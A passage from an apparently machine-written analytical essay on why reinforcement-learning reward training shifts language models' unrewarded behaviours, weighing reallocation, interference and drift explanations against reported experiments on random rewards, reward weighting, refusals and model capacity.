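- If the whole interval for the reward-dependent part lies within two points of zero, the information in the reward makes no important difference.
- If the whole interval lies more than two points from zero, that information matters.
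- Otherwise, the experiment is inconclusive.

In the first hypothetical example, the interval for the reward-dependent part runs from about −11.1 to −4.9, so the information in the reward matters. Under the same rule, the interval for drift runs from about −6.9 to −1.1, so the drift may or may not be large enough to matter.

The plan should also name the behaviours, the number of runs and the step at which the behaviours will be tested. If a researcher tests 20 unrewarded behaviours at the 5% level, about one will appear to change by chance even if none does. Statistical corrections account only for the tests a researcher lists. Mao and colleagues corrected for 290 tests but acknowledge that they chose these analyses after seeing the results. For their experiment with shared responses, they specified six tests before the formal runs began.

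## Does change under random rewards refute the multitask explanation?

Models trained on coin-toss rewards have changed in accuracy, policy entropy and how often they write Python. A coin toss rewards every behaviour equally often on average, so these changes refute the claim that unrewarded behaviour changes only through reallocation. Reallocation could still cause some of the change when rewards are informative.

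### The argument step by step

The case against the multitask explanation runs as follows.

1. The multitask explanation attributes changes in unrewarded behaviour to a reward that favours some other behaviour.
2. A coin toss favours no behaviour.
3. Models trained on coin-toss rewards still change.
4. So behaviour can change without a reward that favours anything.
5. So the multitask explanation is wrong about training with informative rewards.

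Step 1 is accurate only if it describes one cause among several. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how pay affects a worker's effort, but did not claim that only pay could affect it. Step 2 is true by construction, as long as the training has no other reward or penalty.

There is good evidence for step 3 on accuracy and entropy, but little on the behaviours the multitask explanation is supposed to cover. The Greek-language experiment did measure instruction following, which was almost unchanged after a short random-reward run. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3.

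Step 5 does not follow from step 4. If patients improve on a placebo, improvement doesn't require the drug, but the drug may still work. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, for instance, code use rose under random rewards but fell under correct ones. The kind of drift seen in the random run would not explain that fall.

Step 5 follows only with the added premise that random rewards change the same behaviour in the same model about as much as informative rewards do. No published experiment appears to show this for instruction following or refusals.

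### Three ways to read the evidence

Drift might make the economic account unnecessary, but nobody has yet obtained the result that would show this. Chance and clipping can change a model without any scarce resource, whereas Wang and Huang, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, assume scarcity from the start. If instruction following fell by five points under both random and true rewards, scarcity would add nothing to the explanation. That possibility is a good reason to run the comparison.

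A second reading is that drift is a baseline to subtract from the total change. This allows for both drift and an effect of the reward, so it fits the Python results better. But the remaining change could come from either reallocation or interference.

Defenders of the economic account can also argue that something other than effort is scarce. The two main candidates are the model's parameter capacity and its probabilities.

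### Must tasks compete for probability?

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so a random reward that makes one response more likely makes the others less likely in total. On this view, random-reward training also reallocates a scarce resource, so drift is a kind of trade-off.

The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is nearly empty because any change in a model's behaviour moves probability from some responses to others, even a change that improves performance on every task. The economic theory predicts, more specifically, that behaviour will move towards whatever the reward favours.

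The probabilities of a model's possible responses also add up to 1 separately for each prompt. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem with probability 0.5 and declines an unanswerable question with probability 0.6. If training raises the first probability to 0.8, the extra 0.3 comes from wrong answers to the same problem, and the second probability can stay at 0.6. If the second probability falls to 0.4, the change must have come through parameters that both prompts share. That is interference, unless those parameters have too little capacity for both tasks.

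GRPO adds another kind of competition within a prompt, because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, argue that this reduces interference between tasks. Let Sₖ be the direction in parameter space that makes response *k* more likely, and S̄ the average direction for the group. Because the advantages Aₖ add up to zero,

Σ AₖSₖ = Σ Aₖ(Sₖ − S̄).

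Any component that the responses' directions share therefore cancels. For example, if two responses have directions (5, 1) and (5, −1) and advantages of +1 and −1, their sum is (0, 2). Supervised fine-tuning on both would instead add the directions to give (10, 0), a large push in the shared direction. This cancellation between responses to one prompt can make competition between tasks less likely.

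The first token of a response is a better example of options competing for limited probability, since a response can begin in only one way. Wei and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed token probabilities most at this position. On AIME problems, the change there was 9.8 to 106.7 times as large as in the interior of the response. After training on instruction following, the models' most likely first tokens on AIME were ones that had average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% in the original models.

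Those tokens gained probability at the expense of other openings, but the reward applied to instruction-following prompts, not AIME problems. Probabilities must add up to 1 for each prompt separately, so a model could open with a direct answer on instruction-following prompts and a derivation on AIME problems. Direct answers spread to AIME problems because training did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

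### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Wang and Huang's model shows what reallocation would look like in experiments that vary the reward weights or the budget. As in the earlier example, two qualities are worth 1 each, the reward drives half of behaviour (λ = 0.5), and each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Reward and budget | Effort on quality 1 | Effort on quality 2 |
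|---|---|---|
| No informative reward, budget 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight 1 on quality 1, budget 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight 2 on quality 1, budget 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight 1 on both, budget 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight 1 on quality 1, budget 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Raising the reward for quality 1 increases the loss on quality 2. Rewarding both restores quality 2 but takes 0.3 units of effort from quality 1. A larger budget restores quality 2 to its original level without taking effort from quality 1. Interference and drift predict different results.

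| Experiment | Reallocation | Interference | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the weight on the rewarded task | Loss grows | Loss may grow | No systematic effect |
| Reward the neglected task too | It recovers at a cost to the first task | It can recover without that cost | It can recover without that cost |
| Enlarge the scarce resource | Loss shrinks | Loss need not shrink | Loss need not shrink |

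The first experiment needs a second reward for comparison because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying a single reward by ten leaves every advantage unchanged.

Repairing interference can also have a temporary downside. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the loss of general abilities during safety training as interference. Its method uses gradients from small reference datasets to estimate which directions in parameter space matter for those abilities, then removes those directions from the safety updates.

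Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient that would improve general ability is (−1, 0). A full safety step would harm general ability. Removing the first component leaves (0, 4), and a small step in that direction does no harm. But the immediate gain in safety falls from 3² + 4² = 25 to 4² = 16, so safety improves more slowly. Further training might make up this shortfall, which would point to interference. If the shortfall persists, that is better evidence of scarcity. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the removal would leave nothing to train on, and interference would be hard to tell from a fixed trade-off.

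### What happens when reward weights change?

Behaviour follows the larger reward when two rewards conflict. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained models with one reward model that tends to give higher scores to long responses and a second reward for staying near a reference length. A Llama model scored 5.56 on the first reward and 0.37 on the second with ordinary GRPO, and 5.28 and 0.42 with MO-GRPO, which normalises the rewards separately.

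Normalising each reward before adding them together can change the result of training. Suppose a long response scores 7 for quality and 0.2 for length, and a short one scores 3 and 0.8. The totals are 7.2 and 3.8, so GRPO gives the long response an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. If the algorithm normalises each reward first, the advantages cancel and the model doesn't change. Without that step, training favours quality over brevity, which resembles a shift of effort towards the more highly rewarded task. But the two rewards favour opposite responses, so this can happen even if the model isn't short of any resource.

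Length and accuracy are a more useful pair, because a model may need tokens to solve a problem. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) varied the weight on a length reward while training a model to reason about video. The accuracy column averages the three scores the paper reports for each run.

| Length weight relative to task weight | Average accuracy score | Output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8 | 1,180 |
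| 0.5 | 43.5 | 931 |
| 1 | 40.7 | 846 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 468 |
| Set separately for each group (GRAB) | 43.9 | 579 |

Cutting the length from 1,180 to 931 tokens cost no accuracy, so tokens were not scarce in that range. Heavier weights on length did reduce accuracy, as reallocation predicts. However, GRAB, the paper's own weighting method, was more accurate at 579 tokens than the fixed weights were at 846. A shortage of tokens therefore can't account for the whole loss at 846. (That run also lowered the task weight relative to a third reward, for format, so length was not the only thing that changed.)

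Two other methods improved the trade-off by changing how the algorithm combines rewards. *GDPO* (2026) varied the weight on a length reward from 0.25 to 1.0 and consistently got a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than GRPO. *DVAO* (2026) varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and got better combinations of accuracy and brevity across that range. So at least part of the trade-off under the older methods came from the training algorithm, though the model itself could still limit what better algorithms achieve.

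Some pairs of rewards don't compete. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the trade-off curve between accuracy and clarity sometimes shrank to a single point, so giving up accuracy did not improve clarity any further. Accuracy and response length still traded off. All of these experiments rewarded both behaviours, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens to an unrewarded behaviour.

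### Does rewarding the neglected task have a cost?

Shi and colleagues come closest to testing this prediction, because they countered the loss of refusals by replacing some solvable problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training, 8% after ordinary training and 85% after training on data in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

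Adding the unanswerable problems does seem to lower accuracy slightly. Across four models and five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in one. When unanswerable problems made up half the data, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

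Reallocation predicts a loss of this kind, but two other things could explain it. The 50% mixture halved the number of solvable problems, so the models had less practice at mathematics. They may also have learned to decline problems they could have solved, which would be interference. A better test would keep all the solvable problems and add the unanswerable ones. It would also stop training when the refusal rate returned to its original level, since this experiment raised the rate from 8% to 85%, far above the 30% it had fallen from.

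*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested joint training on mathematics and open-ended conversation. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, using either an automatic checker or a reward model trained on human preferences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's responses to another model's.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
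|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts greatly improved conversation and barely reduced mathematics performance, which is evidence against strong competition between the two tasks. When the researchers scored the mathematics half with the checker instead of the reward model, MATH-500 rose by 2.4 points and AlpacaEval fell by 7.5. This hints at a trade-off, but the MATH-500 difference is about the size of its standard error, and Arena-Hard hardly changed.

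These runs do not test whether lost conversational ability can be restored, because training on mathematics alone had already improved conversation. The AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 for the original model to 29.9 for the model trained with the checker.

Yin and colleagues also trained models in stages. A model trained first on chat scored 61.2 on AlpacaEval. Further training with a checker lowered this to 52.2 when the prompts were mathematics problems, but only to 60.4 when they covered many subjects. If rewarding correct answers always drew a resource away from conversation, both sets of prompts should have caused a clear loss. The difference fits interference better, which depends on what the model practised.

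Wei and colleagues found a more persistent conflict when they trained models on mathematics and then on instruction following. In the second stage, they tried KL penalties with coefficients of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The strongest penalty mostly preserved mathematics performance but produced the smallest gains in instruction following, and no coefficient kept both in full. This looks like the trade-off we would expect from reallocation, but the penalty may have caused it by restricting all change. Phan and colleagues avoided such a trade-off by mixing general data back into training.

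### Do the tasks' gradients conflict?

Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the trained task by 6.8 points on average and the other three by 2.3. The only untrained task to decline was mathematics, which fell 0.4 points after training on programming.

They also measured the angle between the parameter changes for different tasks. The average cosine similarity was about 0.00001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For supervised fine-tuning it was about 0.1 or more. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning caused less conflict between tasks than supervised fine-tuning.

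Changes at right angles do not guarantee independent behaviour, though. Training on mathematics also raised the science score, from 34.9% to 42.5%. The model may have learned a habit that helps with both, such as finishing its answers.

Zhu and colleagues then trained one model on all four tasks in sequence and compared it with models trained on one task each. The combined model improved by an average of 10.2 points, against 9.3 for the single-task models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.5 and 6.5. If the tasks had competed for a fixed resource, the combined model should have improved less. However, it got more training in total. All four tasks also reward answers that a program can check, so tasks such as refusal might still conflict with them.

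When the researchers instead added the parameter changes from four separate runs, the merged models kept about 95% of the specialists' performance. Brief further training on 5% of the original data raised this to about 103%. The quick recovery suggests that the initial loss came from interference, because a fixed shortage would have remained.

A task can also dominate joint training for reasons unrelated to its reward. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so bias the shared updates towards those tasks. These tasks did not necessarily improve more, and differences in rewards or advantages did not explain the imbalance. This imbalance could look like a model putting more effort into a more highly rewarded task.

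Rewarding instruction following harmed mathematics in Wei and colleagues' study, but it does not always do so. *VerIF* (2025) trained models on instruction following and found no general decline on other benchmarks, with gains on some, including the school arithmetic test GSM8K. Anyone proposing a fixed trade-off between the two skills would have to explain why it appeared in one study and not the other.

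### Does more capacity reduce the loss?

If parameter capacity is the scarce resource, larger models should lose less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work that fits this prediction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the general test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. However, one study in the review found a loss on a language test that did not depend on model size. Canale's own experiments, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, measure how much training it takes to correct a behaviour, not how much other abilities suffer.

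In Zhu and colleagues' results, training on a mixture of all four tasks gave a smaller average gain than specialist training, by 0.4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter one. If a capacity limit caused this gap, it should have been smaller in the larger model. But both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so this is only weak evidence against a capacity limit.

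Response length has been tested directly even less. For instruction following, the most relevant evidence is still Fu and colleagues' token-cap experiment, which weakly suggests that a shortage of tokens is not the explanation.

Model size is an imperfect test because larger models may also keep tasks more separate, which would reduce interference. They often start out more accurate, so they may need to change less. A fairer experiment would train several sizes of one model family until each had gained the same amount on the rewarded task, then compare how much their unrewarded behaviour degraded. Repeating the experiment with a reward for that behaviour would show whether smaller models have to lose more performance on the original task to recover it.
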